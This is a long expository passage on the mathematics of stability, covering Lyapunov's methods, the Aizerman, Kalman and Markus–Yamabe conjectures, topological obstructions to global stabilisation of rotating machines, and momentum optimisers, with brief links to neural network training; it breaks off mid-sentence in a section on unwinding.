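# Topological obstructions to global optimisation and control, and why local stability does not imply global stability

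## Stable points, basins of attraction and the shape of a space

Stability theory studies how a system behaves after a disturbance. A hanging pendulum that is knocked will swing until friction drains its energy, then hang straight down again. Control engineers want an aircraft on autopilot to recover in the same way. People who train neural networks hope for something much stronger, that training will end with a good result wherever it starts. A system may return to its goal after every small disturbance and still, from a more distant start, settle somewhere else or never settle at all. A better design often fixes this, but sometimes no design can, because the shape of the set of possible states rules out the wanted behaviour. Mathematicians call this a topological obstruction. Topology is the study of the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending.

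### States, flows and equilibria

The *state space* of a system is the set of all states it can be in. For a pendulum, a state consists of an angle and an angular velocity. A *flow* is a rule that carries each starting state continuously forward in time. Running it for no time changes nothing, and running it for three seconds and then for two gives the same result as running it for five, so the future depends only on the present state. The flow usually comes from a differential equation x′ = f(x), where f assigns a velocity to every state. An *equilibrium* is a state that the flow leaves unchanged, which means that f is zero there.

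*Topological Obstructions to Stability and Stabilization* (Jongeneel and Moulay, 2023) defines an equilibrium as *asymptotically stable* if it has two separate properties, Lyapunov stability and attractivity. Lyapunov stability means that trajectories remain within any chosen distance of the equilibrium for ever, provided they start close enough to it. Attractivity means that all trajectories starting in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium converge to it.

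An equilibrium can attract every starting point and still be unstable. Suppose a point at angle θ on a circle moves with velocity θ′ = 1 − cos θ. The velocity is zero at θ = 0 and positive everywhere else, so the point always moves in the same direction and converges to 0 from any start. But a point that starts just past 0, however close, must first travel almost all the way round the circle, so the equilibrium is unstable. Distinctions like this are easily lost. Loría and Panteley, in *Stability, as told by its developers*, complain that confusion over fundamental concepts has become established over the years, with authors repeating one another's errors at third hand.

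The *basin of attraction* of an asymptotically stable equilibrium is the set of all initial states that converge to it. If the basin is the whole state space, the equilibrium is *globally asymptotically stable*. If the basin omits only a set of zero volume, as a line has zero area in a plane, the equilibrium is *almost globally stable*. These terms also apply to an *attractor*, a stable set of one or more states to which all nearby states converge. For example, the steady gait of a walking robot is an attractor that forms a closed loop.

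### Lyapunov's two methods

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov made the study of stability rigorous in his 1892 thesis, which gives two ways to establish stability without solving the equations.

Lyapunov's first method is linearisation, which replaces f near an equilibrium with its best linear approximation. The coefficients of this approximation form the Jacobian, the square matrix of the partial derivatives of f. Solutions of the linear system combine terms that grow or shrink like e^(λt), where each λ is an eigenvalue of the Jacobian. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, every term decays to zero. Close enough to the equilibrium, the neglected part of f is too small to prevent this decay, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the equilibrium is unstable. If the largest real part is zero, linearisation cannot determine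 whether the equilibrium is stable.

The eigenvalues at a stable equilibrium do not determine the size of its basin of attraction. Consider x′ = −x + x³/r², where r is any positive number. The slope of the right-hand side at 0 is −1 for every r, so these systems all have the same linearisation there. But the other two equilibria are at r and −r, and the basin of 0 is the interval between them, so its width depends on r and can be any positive number.

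The second method can prove convergence from a region of known size. It requires finding a function V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere and strictly decreasing along the flow, as the energy of a system with friction tends to run down. Checking the decrease takes only f and the derivatives of V. Suppose the set of states where V is at most some value c is closed and bounded, and V decreases everywhere in it except at the equilibrium. Then no trajectory can leave the set and all of them converge to the equilibrium, so the whole set lies inside the basin. For x′ = −x³, the slope at 0 is zero and the first method is inconclusive, but V = x²/2 changes at the rate −x⁴, which proves that every trajectory on the line converges to 0.

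A converse also holds. In the version that Jongeneel and Moulay state, a closed and bounded set is an attractor exactly when a function of this kind exists on its entire basin. The second method can therefore succeed in principle for every such attractor, but it often fails in practice because nobody has a general recipe for finding V, and failing to find one proves nothing about the system.

### A landscape with two valleys

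One variable is enough for a point to be locally stable but not globally stable. An example is the loss L(x) = (x² − 1)²/4, where x is a number and a loss is a quantity that one wants to make small. Its graph has two valleys, at −1 and +1, where the loss is zero, and a hump of height 1/4 between them. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, moves downhill in steps. As the step size shrinks to zero, the motion approaches the *gradient flow*, which here is x′ = x − x³.

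The equilibria are −1, 0 and +1. The derivative of x − x³ is 1 − 3x², which equals −2 at ±1 and +1 at 0, so by linearisation ±1 are stable and 0 is unstable. Showing that a whole region converges requires Lyapunov's second method. On the positive half-line, we can use V = (ln x)², which is zero only at x = 1. Its rate of change is 2(1 − x²) ln x, which is negative everywhere else on the half-line. Every positive start therefore goes to +1 and, by symmetry, every negative start goes to −1. A start at 0 never moves. Starts close to 0 move away slowly, because their distance from 0 at first grows only like e^t. Reaching 0.7 takes about 4.6 units of time from 0.01 and about 13.8 from one millionth.

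Here both valleys are equally good, so it hardly matters which one a run ends in. Adding 0.1x to the loss tilts the landscape slightly, so that the left valley floor has a loss of about −0.10 and the right one about +0.10. Both minima are still asymptotically stable, and every run that starts above roughly x = 0.10 ends in the right valley, which is now the worse one. The shape of the loss near the bottom of that valley does not show that a better one exists.

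Real training takes finite steps, and the division into two basins that holds for the flow can fail when those steps are large. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, runs gradient descent on the untilted double well at growing step sizes. A minimum with curvature λ holds nearby iterates only while the step size is below 2/λ. Both minima here have curvature 2, so they lose stability at step size 1. Beyond that, the iterates first alternate between two values, then among more, and near 1.6 they move chaotically between the valleys.

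### Nearby starts, almost all starts, every start

A claim of convergence may cover starting points near the goal, almost all starting points, or every starting point. Linearisation can establish the first and weakest claim. A Lyapunov function V establishes the strongest if it decreases along trajectories throughout the space and its sets V ≤ c are all closed and bounded.

For the middle one Rantzer (2001), in *A dual to Lyapunov's stability theorem*, found a separate test. Instead of V it uses a density ρ, which one can picture as the density of a substance that appears at every point of the space and drifts along with the flow. If the net outflow, the divergence of ρf, is positive almost everywhere, and ρ is well behaved away from the goal, then almost all starts converge. One of his examples is the planar system

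x₁′ = −2x₁ + x₁² − x₂²,  x₂′ = −2x₂ + 2x₁x₂,

with equilibria at (0, 0) and (2, 0). The density 1/|x|⁴ passes the test, so almost all trajectories tend to the origin. The exceptions start on the half-line x₂ = 0, x₁ ≥ 2: the point (2, 0) stays put and the rest run off to infinity. No Lyapunov function could certify the whole plane, because the claim would be false.

Whether convergence from "almost all" starting points is good enough depends on how the starting point is chosen. A random draw from a smooth distribution has zero probability of landing in a set of zero volume, but an adversary can choose a point in that set. The guarantee also does not limit how long a trajectory takes or how far it strays. In this system, a trajectory that starts just off the bad half-line travels a very long way out before it turns back.

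It also matters whether the goal is to reach any point of lowest loss or a particular one. In the untilted double well, almost every starting point leads to a point of lowest loss, but neither minimum is almost globally stable because each attracts only half the line. A proof that training reaches a point of lowest loss may not show which one it reaches.

### Circles, spheres and shrinking to a point

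The two valleys result from the particular flow, not from the state space, which is a line. On the same line, the flow x′ = 1 − x sends every starting point to +1. On a circle, no flow can send every starting point to a single stable point.

A circle is the simplest closed *manifold*, a space that looks flat up close, whatever its overall shape. A short piece of a circle looks like a line, and a small patch of a sphere looks like a plane, which is why a town map can ignore the earth's curvature. Manifolds arise wherever something rotates. The possible angles of a pendulum form a circle, and the possible combinations of angle and velocity form a cylinder.

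Suppose a flow on the circle has an asymptotically stable equilibrium p. Near p the velocity points towards p, so it is clockwise on one side and anticlockwise on the other. Since the velocity varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere on the rest of the circle. That point is a second equilibrium, and a system that starts there never reaches p. Global asymptotic stability is therefore impossible on the circle, but almost global stability is possible. With θ′ = −sin θ, for example, every starting point except θ = π leads to the stable equilibrium at θ = 0. Similarly, the sphere has flows from the north pole to the south pole in which every starting point except the north pole leads to the south pole.

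This argument relies only on the closed loop and the absence of jumps, not on masses, friction or a formula for the velocity, so it covers every continuous flow on the circle. That makes the obstruction topological, and more effort, better tuning or a stronger motor cannot remove it. Jongeneel and Moulay list the options for the circle: one can cut it, and so allow a jump in the velocity; accept a few bad starts; ask only for local stability; or require every start to reach the point without requiring nearby starts to stay close to it, as with the flow 1 − cos θ. The same difficulty arises for the orientations of a solid body in space. *Rotational motion with almost global stability* analyses a rule for correcting an estimated orientation that succeeds from almost all starts, and notes that some trajectories will always fail "for topological reasons".

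A property called contractibility underlies these cases. A space is *contractible* if it can be shrunk continuously to a single point without leaving the space. Formally, this requires a continuous family of maps from the space to itself, indexed by a parameter s running from 0 to 1, that starts by leaving every point where it is and ends by sending them all to the same point. A disc is contractible because multiplying every position, measured from its centre, by 1 − s shrinks the disc to its centre. A circle is not contractible. An elastic band lying in a circular groove can slide and stretch along the groove, but it cannot gather at one point unless it is cut. The surface of a ball is not contractible either.

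Jongeneel and Moulay prove this for every closed manifold (one of finite extent with no edge) of dimension one or more. The proof is by counting how many points of the moving sheet lie over a typical target point. At first there is one. As the sheet deforms it can fold, and a fold adds or removes layers in pairs, so the number stays odd. If the whole sheet ended up at one point, the number over any other point would be zero, which is even, so this cannot happen. The argument fails for a disc because a disc has an edge, and an edge sweeping across the target can remove a single layer. The result matters for stability because the basin of an asymptotically stable equilibrium is always contractible.

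### Training a system and letting it act

The claim that an AI system will converge to good behaviour may refer to either of two dynamical systems. In training, the state is the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and gradient descent changes them. After training, the weights are fixed and the state is the part of the world that changes, such as the joints of a robot or the text of a conversation as the model extends it. Farid makes this distinction for language models, whose weights do not change while they generate text.

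Both systems depart slightly from the definitions. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) includes the optimiser's stored quantities in the training state along with the weights, and allows the data to change from step to step, so the rule of motion varies with time. In text generation, the state is the whole text so far, which only grows. The weights range over Euclidean space, which can be contracted to a point, as a disc can. The line in the double-well example can also be contracted to a point, but not every starting point on it leads to the same valley, so this property does not guarantee global stability.

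Stable training does not guarantee a stable controlled system, nor the reverse. Training can converge stably to a controller that lets the pendulum fall, and a training procedure that fails from most starting weights can still produce an excellent controller. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train a small network with 177 parameters to balance an inverted pendulum, along with a second network that serves as Lyapunov's V. A solver then checks, cell by cell, that V decreases across a square of angles and speeds, except in a small patch around the upright position where the decrease is too slight to verify. For their best type of V, the certified part of the basin had an average area of 132 within a training square of area 576. Extending the check outwards, without retraining, raised the average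 to 821. Because the check omits the patch around upright, it guarantees that the pendulum gets close to upright and stays close, which is slightly weaker than asymptotic stability.

The certificate is a strong result about the controller's behaviour over a wide region of pendulum states, but according to the same paper, joint training "often fails to converge" when both networks start from random weights. The procedure therefore first teaches the controller to imitate a standard one computed from the linearised pendulum, then fits V to that controller, and only afterwards trains the two together.

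Their choice of state space also matters. The equations let the angle run along a line, from −12 to 12 radians in the training square, so an upright pendulum and one that is upright after a full turn count as different states. V must decrease at the second state too, so the controller pushes a pendulum that is already upright out of position to undo the turn, which engineers call unwinding. Topology allows a single globally stable point on the plane of angles and speeds. But the real pendulum's states form a cylinder, where the same rule would prescribe two different torques for the same position.

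## 1949 to 1997: the conjectures that local stability everywhere gives global stability

Linearising a system at its equilibrium does not determine the size of the basin. In the middle of the twentieth century, several engineers and mathematicians conjectured that a system would be globally stable if its linearisation at every state had stable eigenvalues. The idea grew out of work on steam engines. In 1868 about 75,000 engines in England alone had Watt speed governors, and accidents were common, as Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues (2021) recount in *The birth of the global stability theory*. In 1877 the Petersburg engineer Vyshnegradsky worked out when a linearised model of engine and governor is stable. He conjectured, on engineering grounds, that the same conditions would bring the real machine to steady running from any initial state. Dry friction makes the true equations discontinuous,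 and Andronov and Maier proved him right only in the 1940s. Mark Aizerman learned of their result at Andronov's seminar in Moscow, and in 1949 he asked how far it generalises.

### Feedback loops with one nonlinear part

Aizerman's question concerns systems of the form

x′ = Px + qφ(σ),  σ = r·x,

where P is a matrix, q and r are vectors, and φ is a function of one variable with φ(0) = 0. Everything in the loop is linear except one component, such as a valve or a motor, which receives the signal σ and responds with φ(σ). If the component is linear too, φ(σ) = kσ for some gain k, and the eigenvalues of a single matrix decide stability. Suppose the loop is stable for every gain between k₁ and k₂. Aizerman asked whether it remains globally stable when φ is any curve lying between the lines k₁σ and k₂σ.

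In 1952 Krasovsky disproved the conjecture with a counterexample that has only two state variables and in which some solutions run off to infinity. The conjecture seems plausible because at each moment φ(σ) equals kσ for k = φ(σ)/σ, so the state always moves as one of the stable linear systems would move it. But k changes as the state moves, and a system that keeps switching between stable rules need not be stable.

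In 1957 Rudolf Kalman proposed a more cautious version of Aizerman's conjecture. Aizerman had restricted the ratio φ(σ)/σ, which still lets the curve be very steep or very flat in places. Kalman also required the slope φ′(σ) to stay between k₁ and k₂, and thought it intuitively clear that every solution would then converge to one equilibrium. This is true for systems with up to three state variables but can fail with four or more.

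In the counterexamples to Kalman's conjecture, the only equilibrium is stable, yet some trajectories settle into a permanent oscillation. Kuznetsov and colleagues call an oscillation *hidden* if each equilibrium has a small neighbourhood that lies outside the oscillation's basin of attraction. One can find the opposite kind, a self-excited oscillation, by starting a simulation near an unstable equilibrium and waiting. That method fails for a hidden oscillation. In these counterexamples, trajectories that start near the equilibrium return to it and give no indication of where else to look.

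The Soviet mathematician Keldysh studied a two-variable model of a damper for aircraft flutter. For one choice of parameters, the resting states lie inside an unstable closed orbit, which itself lies inside a stable one. A trajectory that starts inside the inner orbit comes to rest, while one that starts outside it oscillates forever. Using an approximate method, Keldysh predicted that both orbits exist whenever a certain damping parameter is below about −2.08 (in suitable units). Kuznetsov and colleagues found neither orbit in a simulation at −2.095, so his estimate was slightly off.

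*Coexistence of hidden attractors and multistability in counterexamples to the Kalman conjecture* (Kuznetsov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2019) describes a loop with four state variables in which three hidden oscillations coexist with the stable equilibrium. All earlier counterexamples had only one hidden oscillation.

### The conjecture of Markus and Yamabe

Markus and Yamabe (1960), in *Global Stability Criteria for Differential Systems*, dropped the feedback loop and considered any system x′ = f(x) on n-dimensional Euclidean space, with f continuously differentiable and f(0) = 0. The conjecture now named after them is that if all eigenvalues of the Jacobian J(x) have negative real parts at every point x, then every solution tends to 0. Kalman's conjecture is a special case. The Jacobian of his loop is P + φ′(σ)qrᵀ, the matrix of the linear loop with gain φ′(σ), so his condition on the slope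 ensures that its eigenvalues have negative real parts everywhere.

With one variable the conjecture is obvious, since a function with negative slope everywhere is positive to the left of its zero and negative to the right. Markus and Yamabe also proved it for triangular systems, in which the first variable depends only on itself, the second only on itself and the first, and so on, so the variables settle one after another.

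In the plane, there is good reason to expect local stability everywhere to give global stability. The sum of the eigenvalues is the rate at which the flow expands areas, so the hypothesis makes every area shrink. But a closed orbit would enclose a region that the flow maps onto itself, leaving its area unchanged, so oscillations are impossible. The remaining step, showing that no solution escapes to infinity, was much harder. Meisters and Olech proved it for polynomial systems in 1988, and Feßler and Gutierrez independently proved it for all planar systems in 1993. The area argument fails in three dimensions because the sum of the eigenvalues there determines only how volumes change, and a closed curve encloses no volume.

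Markus and Yamabe already had an example that called for caution. It is a linear system in the plane, x′ = A(t)x, whose matrix changes with time:

A(t) = −I + R + (3/2)v(t)v(t)ᵀ,  v(t) = (cos t, −sin t).

The term −I shrinks every vector at rate 1, R turns it clockwise at one radian per unit time, and the last term stretches it at rate 3/2 along the direction v(t). The eigenvalues of A(t) are −1/4 ± (√7/4)i at every moment, so each A(t), held fixed, would bring the state to 0. If v were fixed, R would turn the state out of the direction that stretches and into the one that shrinks. Because v(t) turns clockwise at the same speed as R turns the state, a state that starts along v stays along it and grows like e^(t/2), at the net rate 3/2 − 1.

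The conjecture excludes rules that change with time, but something similar happens under a fixed rule. A small gap δ between two neighbouring trajectories obeys δ′ = J(x(t))δ, and the matrix J(x(t)) changes because the state moves. Markus and Yamabe turned their example into a fixed rule, but only by using infinitely many equations. In 1994 Bernat and Llibre, building on ideas of Barabanov, constructed a counterexample with four variables and a periodic orbit. The conjecture remained open in three dimensions, and for polynomial systems in any dimension above two. A positive answer for polynomials would also have proved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse.

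### Three equations that escape to infinity

The answer was no, and the counterexample is short enough to check by hand. In 1997 Cima, van den Essen and colleagues, in *A polynomial counterexample to the Markus-Yamabe Conjecture*, published the system

x′ = −x + z(x + yz)²,  y′ = −y − (x + yz)²,  z′ = −z.

Write u = x + yz, whose partial derivatives are 1, z and y. The Jacobian is then

| | ∂/∂x | ∂/∂y | ∂/∂z |
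|---|---|---|---|
| x′ | −1 + 2zu | 2z²u | u² + 2yzu |
| y′ | −2u | −1 − 2zu | −2yu |
| z′ | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The zeros in the bottom row make −1 an eigenvalue. The other two eigenvalues are those of the upper-left two-by-two block, whose trace is −2 and whose determinant is (−1 + 2zu)(−1 − 2zu) + 4z²u² = 1. They solve λ² + 2λ + 1 = 0, so both are also −1. All three eigenvalues are therefore −1 at every point, so the origin is asymptotically stable.

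One solution is x = 18e^t, y = −12e^(2t) and z = e^(−t). Here yz = −12e^t, so u = 6e^t and u² = 36e^(2t). The right-hand side of the first equation is then −18e^t + 36e^t = 18e^t, which is x′. The second gives 12e^(2t) − 36e^(2t) = −24e^(2t), which is y′, and the third gives −e^(−t), which is z′. The solution passes through (18, −12, 1) at time 0 and escapes to infinity, although the eigenvalues are as favourable at every point on its path as at the origin.

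The eigenvalues don't show how much a solution can grow before it decays. The linear system x′ = −x + 100y, y′ = −y has both eigenvalues at −1, but from the start (0, 1) its first variable climbs to about 37 at time 1 before decaying. The coefficient 100 could be any number without changing the eigenvalues. In a linear system like this one, every solution eventually decays to zero. In a nonlinear system, the state may by then have moved to where the Jacobian amplifies it again. At (18, −12, 1) the gap between two nearby states can widen at an instantaneous rate of at least 11, and the largest possible rate keeps increasing along the escaping solution.

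The 1997 example escapes but does not oscillate, and for a while it seemed that polynomial systems might at least be free of oscillations. Meisters, reviewing Bernat and Llibre's paper, wrote that a periodic orbit "is surely impossible" for a polynomial system that satisfies the hypothesis. Castañeda and Rebollo-Perdomo (2026), in *A family of Hurwitz polynomial vector fields in ℝ³*, proved him wrong with a system in three dimensions, which they arrived at through an exploratory dialogue with ChatGPT before proving its properties themselves. In terms of the distance r from the z-axis and the angle θ around it, the equations are

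r′ = −(μr/21)(21r⁴ − 125r² + 400z² + 100),  θ′ = 1 + ε(z + r²/10),  z′ = −z − r²/10.

For μ = 1/1000 and ε = 1/10, all eigenvalues have negative real parts everywhere. Yet the circle r = 2, z = −2/5 is an attracting periodic orbit, and the basins of the circle and the origin meet along a surface close to the cylinder r = 1.

The parameter ε affects only how fast the state goes round the axis, so r and z evolve in the same way when ε = 0, with the same two attractors. But when ε = 0, the eigenvalue test fails on the circle r = 1, z = −1/10. Adding a little variation in the speed of rotation is therefore enough to make a system pass the test everywhere without changing where its trajectories end up.

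All of these failures, like that of the double well, come from the particular flow and not from the topology of the space. On the same Euclidean space, every trajectory of the system x′ = −x, y′ = −y, z′ = −z converges to the origin, and this system has the same eigenvalues as the 1997 example.

### Conditions that are strong enough

A better test checks directly whether trajectories approach one another. The Jacobian J is the sum of its symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and a remainder that only rotates. If two trajectories differ by a vector v, the rate of change of |v|²/2 is the average of v·Jv along the straight segment between them, and v·Jv = v·Sv because the rotating part contributes nothing. So if all eigenvalues of S are negative everywhere, the distance between any two trajectories decreases, which is called *contraction*. Hartman (1961), in *On Stability in the Large for Systems of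 Ordinary Differential Equations*, used this identity to show that every solution then converges to the equilibrium, if there is one. Contraction alone does not guarantee an equilibrium. For example, the system x′ = e^(−x) contracts, but it has no equilibrium and all its solutions go to infinity. If the eigenvalues of S stay below some fixed −c, with c > 0, an equilibrium must exist and distances shrink at least as fast as e^(−ct).

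Markus and Yamabe give the example x′ = −2x + cos y, y′ = sin²x − y. S has trace −3 and determinant at least 1 everywhere, so its eigenvalues never exceed about −0.38. We can therefore conclude, without solving the equations or locating the equilibrium, that every trajectory converges to it.

For a gradient flow, the eigenvalue test and the contraction test are equivalent, because the Jacobian is minus the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This matrix is symmetric, so J and S are the same. The Markus–Yamabe conjecture is therefore true for gradient flows in every dimension. This is of limited help for training, because the hypothesis requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction at every point, as a single bowl does. The double well violates this condition at the hump, and the losses of neural networks generally violate it too.

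Contraction is sufficient for global stability but not necessary. The linear system with coefficient 100 is globally stable, yet it fails the contraction test. Measuring y in units a hundred times smaller changes the coefficient to 1, and the system then passes. Markus and Yamabe allowed for such changes of scale. They also considered curved spaces and showed that uniform contraction is possible there only if the whole space is a stretched copy of Euclidean space.

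Russell Smith, followed by Michael Li and James Muldowney, developed *autonomous convergence theorems*, which replace the requirement that the flow shrink distances with a weaker one, typically that it shrink two-dimensional areas. In Smith's version, the two largest eigenvalues of S must have a negative sum everywhere, so one direction may stretch if the others shrink enough. This rules out closed orbits, because the flow would map the smallest surface spanning such an orbit to a smaller one with the same edge. If trajectories also remain bounded, each one converges to an equilibrium, and if there is only one equilibrium, they all converge to it.

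For loops of Aizerman's type, engineers also developed tests based on how the linear part responds to each frequency. When Vasile Popov announced one in 1959, Aizerman doubted it and asked a young colleague, Rosenwasser, to find the error, but Rosenwasser confirmed that the test was correct. The later O'Shea–Zames–Falb test applies when the nonlinearity's slope is restricted as in Kalman's conjecture. It was not known whether every stable loop passes this test until Kharitenko (2026) presented one that fails it in *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails*.

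### Learning rules that are not gradient flows

Most neural networks do not train by plain gradient descent. A common addition is momentum, which carries part of the previous step over into the next one:

x_{t+1} = x_t − γL′(x_t) + β(x_t − x_{t−1}).

The state now consists of the last two positions, and everything in the rule is linear except L′, the slope of the loss. This is Kalman's feedback loop in discrete time, with the curvature of the loss as the slope of the nonlinear part. *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D* (Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues, 2026) discusses the connection. By Kalman's reasoning, settings of γ and β that converge on every parabola with curvature between 1 and 25 should converge on every loss whose curvature stays in that range.

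Boris Polyak's heavy-ball method can cycle for ever on a loss with a single valley, even though it converges from starts close enough to the minimum. His classic settings for curvatures between 1 and 25 are a step size of γ = 1/9 and a momentum of β = 4/9. Suppose the loss has its minimum at 0, with curvature 24.5 to the left of x = 4 and curvature 7 to the right, so that L′(x) is 24.5x up to 4 and 98 + 7(x − 4) beyond. If the first two positions are 11 and 4, the slope at 4 is 98 and the next position is 4 − 98/9 − 28/9 = −10. The slope there is −245, so the next position is −10 + 245/9 − 56/9 = 11. The method then returns to 4 and repeats the cycle. Plain gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches the minimum from every start.

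*Two Answers on Heavy-Ball Dynamics* (2026) proves that Polyak's settings converge from every start on every such loss exactly when κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, is below 9 + 4√5, or about 17.9. More cautious settings converge for larger ratios too, but they lose most of the speed. On parabolas with large κ, Polyak's settings need a number of steps proportional to √κ, while gradient descent needs a number proportional to κ. Hernanz (2026), in *The Optimal Rate Constant of Heavy-Ball Momentum on Smooth Strongly Convex Functions*, shows that the best fixed settings that converge on every loss in the class are only about four times faster than gradient descent when κ is large.

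Adam, the most widely used optimiser for large models, is not a gradient flow either. It combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight, computed from a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Several learners together also need not follow a gradient flow, even if each descends its own loss. If one learner adjusts x to reduce xy while another adjusts y to increase it, then x′ = −y and y′ = x, and the pair circles the equilibrium forever. In some games, no learning rule reaches equilibrium from every starting point.

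## 1964 to 2000: how the shape of a space rules out a global attractor

The obstruction on the circle comes from the shape of the space, unlike the counterexamples to the Markus–Yamabe conjecture, which depend on particular flows. It follows from a general theorem that the basin of attraction of an asymptotically stable equilibrium is contractible. The theorem holds because the flow continuously shrinks the basin to the equilibrium. A state space that is not contractible therefore cannot be the basin of such an equilibrium, whatever equations govern the motion.

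### The flow as a contraction

Let p be an asymptotically stable equilibrium with basin B, and let φ(t, x) be the state that the flow reaches from x after time t. The flow itself contracts B to p if its clock is squeezed so that infinite time fits into the unit interval:

H(s, x) = φ(s/(1 − s), x) for s < 1,  H(1, x) = p.

No time has passed at s = 0, one unit has passed at s = 1/2, and ninety-nine units have passed at s = 0.99. Points stay in B because every state on a trajectory that converges to p also converges to p. The remaining step is to check that H is continuous at s = 1.

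For any neighbourhood U of p, stability gives a smaller neighbourhood V such that trajectories starting in V never leave U. By attraction, the trajectory from a given x is in V at some time T. Because the flow is continuous, trajectories that start close enough to x are also in V at time T, and they stay in U from then on. So for s close enough to 1, H sends x and all points near it into U. Since U can be arbitrarily small, H is continuous at s = 1, and B is contractible. Jongeneel and Moulay take the theorem in this form from Eduardo Sontag's textbook on control theory.

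In an older and stronger version, B is a stretched copy of Euclidean space. The proof uses a lemma of Morton Brown and John Stallings, which John Milnor presented in a 1964 survey. By this lemma, if every closed and bounded piece of a manifold lies inside some copy of an open ball, the whole manifold is a copy of Euclidean space. Let K be a closed and bounded piece of the basin. Each point of K has a neighbourhood that the flow brings into a small ball around p and keeps there. Finitely many of these cover K, so at some time T all of K is inside the ball. Running the flow backwards for time T then stretches the ball into a region that contains K. (If some trajectories run off to infinity in finite backward time, we first slow the flow far from p, which leaves the paths unchanged.) F. Wesley Wilson published a theorem of this kind in 1967, and Bhatia and Szegő included it in their 1970 book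 on stability.

The second version also excludes some contractible spaces. In 1935 J. H. C. Whitehead described a three-dimensional manifold that is contractible but is not a copy of Euclidean space, so no flow on it has a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium. Every copy of Euclidean space does have such an equilibrium under some flow, since one can transfer x′ = −x to it. A manifold therefore allows a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium exactly when it is a copy of Euclidean space, although the motors of a particular machine may be unable to produce the required flow.

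### Convergence without stability

The proof uses stability only to show that H is continuous. Bhat and Bernstein (2000), in *A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational motion*, show why stability is needed with the flow θ′ = sin²(θ/2) on the circle, where every trajectory converges to 0 but 0 is unstable. Since sin²(θ/2) = (1 − cos θ)/2, this is the earlier example θ′ = 1 − cos θ at half speed.

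Its solutions satisfy cot(θ/2) = cot(θ₀/2) − t/2, where θ₀ is the starting angle. A point starting at a small positive angle ε takes about 4/ε units of time to reach the opposite side of the circle, which is 400 units for ε = 0.01. Points that start closer to 0 take longer, with no upper limit on the time. At every finite time the moved points cover the whole circle, so rescaling time to make t = ∞ correspond to s = 1 gives a family of maps that is discontinuous at s = 1.

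The shape of the circle therefore rules out only the combination of stability and attraction from every start.

### Attractors with more than one state

A similar argument works for an attractor A of many states, provided A is closed and bounded. Let V be a Lyapunov function for A. The flow carries every state in the basin into the set V ≤ c in finite time. Stopping each state when it first arrives there shrinks the basin continuously onto that set, which fits A as tightly as we like if c is small enough. Emmanuel Moulay and Sanjay Bhat proved this in 2010. If A is a smooth curve or surface, the basin shrinks onto A itself, so the basin and A have the same number of separate pieces and the same kinds of holes.

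A walking robot's gait, for example, is a loop, and its basin must have a hole like the loop's, so the gait cannot attract every state of a Euclidean space. In the double well, the two minima together form an attractor with two pieces, while the line has only one, so some starting points, such as 0, must reach neither minimum. Likewise, if a network's lowest-loss weights form two separate attractors under any gradient flow, some starting weights must lead to neither.

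Replacing a single goal state with a larger set of goal states does not always make global stabilisation possible. Jongeneel and Moulay consider a satellite that must point in a given direction but may be at any angle about that axis, so its goal is a circle of orientations. The satellite's state space can be continuously shrunk onto the three-dimensional set of all orientations, but that set cannot be continuously shrunk to a circle. Therefore, no continuous feedback makes the circle attract every state.

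Unbounded attractors need more care, and they matter for training because the best weights of a network with far more weights than data points often form an unbounded set. Wilson claimed in 1967 that the basin of any smooth attractor, bounded or not, has the shape of a thin band around it. In 2022 Lin, Yao and Cao found a counterexample. The state space is the plane without the point (1, 0), the attractor A is the rest of the unit circle, and every state except the origin moves straight towards the circle. A is an open arc, which is contractible, but its basin, the plane without (1, 0) and the origin, has two holes.

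*On topological properties of closed attractors* (Jongeneel, 2026) gives the exact condition under which a closed attractor A and its basin share a shape, provided that the attraction is uniform. Uniform means that, for any given closeness to A, one time limit covers all starts within some fixed distance of A. Roughly, the condition is that a band of constant width around A can slide continuously onto A within the basin while the points of A stay fixed. In the counterexample, every such band goes all the way round the missing point, so it cannot slide onto an arc with a gap. In Euclidean space, it is enough that every point within some fixed distance of A has a single nearest point in A. If a set of best weights meets this condition and uniformly attracts every start, it must be contractible, because the space of weights is. A ring-shaped valley of best weights therefore cannot uniformly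 attract every start.

### Pendulums, tops and spacecraft

Bhat and Bernstein applied the argument to machines that rotate. The state of such a machine is its position and velocity. Attaching to each position the vector space of velocities possible there gives a *vector bundle* over the set of positions. The simplest example is the pendulum's cylinder, which is a circle with a line attached at every point. The cylinder is unbounded, so the fact that closed manifolds are not contractible does not apply to it directly.

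No continuous flow on a vector bundle over a closed manifold Q (of dimension one or more) has a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium. Suppose there were one, with Q as the set of positions a machine can take. We could start the machine at rest from each position in Q and record only its position as it moves. Rescale time so that s runs from 0 at the start to 1 in the limit of infinite time. Each position is then unchanged at s = 0 and has moved to the goal at s = 1. This family of maps would continuously contract Q to a point, which is impossible for such a manifold. The machine need not stay at rest on the way, because the proof uses only its position.

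Their examples include:

| Machine | Set of positions |
|---|---|
| Pendulum | circle |
| Double pendulum | torus |
| Pendulum free to swing in any direction | sphere |
| Spinning top with a fixed tip | rotation group SO(3), the set of all orientations |
| Spacecraft with reaction wheels | SO(3) combined with one circle per wheel |

Loosely speaking, the theorem covers every mechanical system with at least one part that can turn all the way round. It still applies if the controller has a continuously changing memory, because the memory only adds variables to the state and the same proof works. It does not apply to a control rule that switches abruptly.

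For the spinning top, the goal is usually "sleeping" motion, in which the top spins steadily about an upright axis. Bernstein himself had co-written two papers with "global asymptotic stabilization" of a spinning top in their titles. But the directions of the spin axis form a sphere, so the theorem rules out stabilization from every starting direction. The 1995 paper's controller works if the axis starts in an open hemisphere, and the 1997 paper's works from every direction but one.

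### Unwinding

Some controllers seem to contradict the theorem. Take a body that turns about a fixed axis, with moment of inertia 1, and apply the torque u = −kθ − cω, where θ is the angle, ω the angular velocity, and k and c are positive. The angle then obeys

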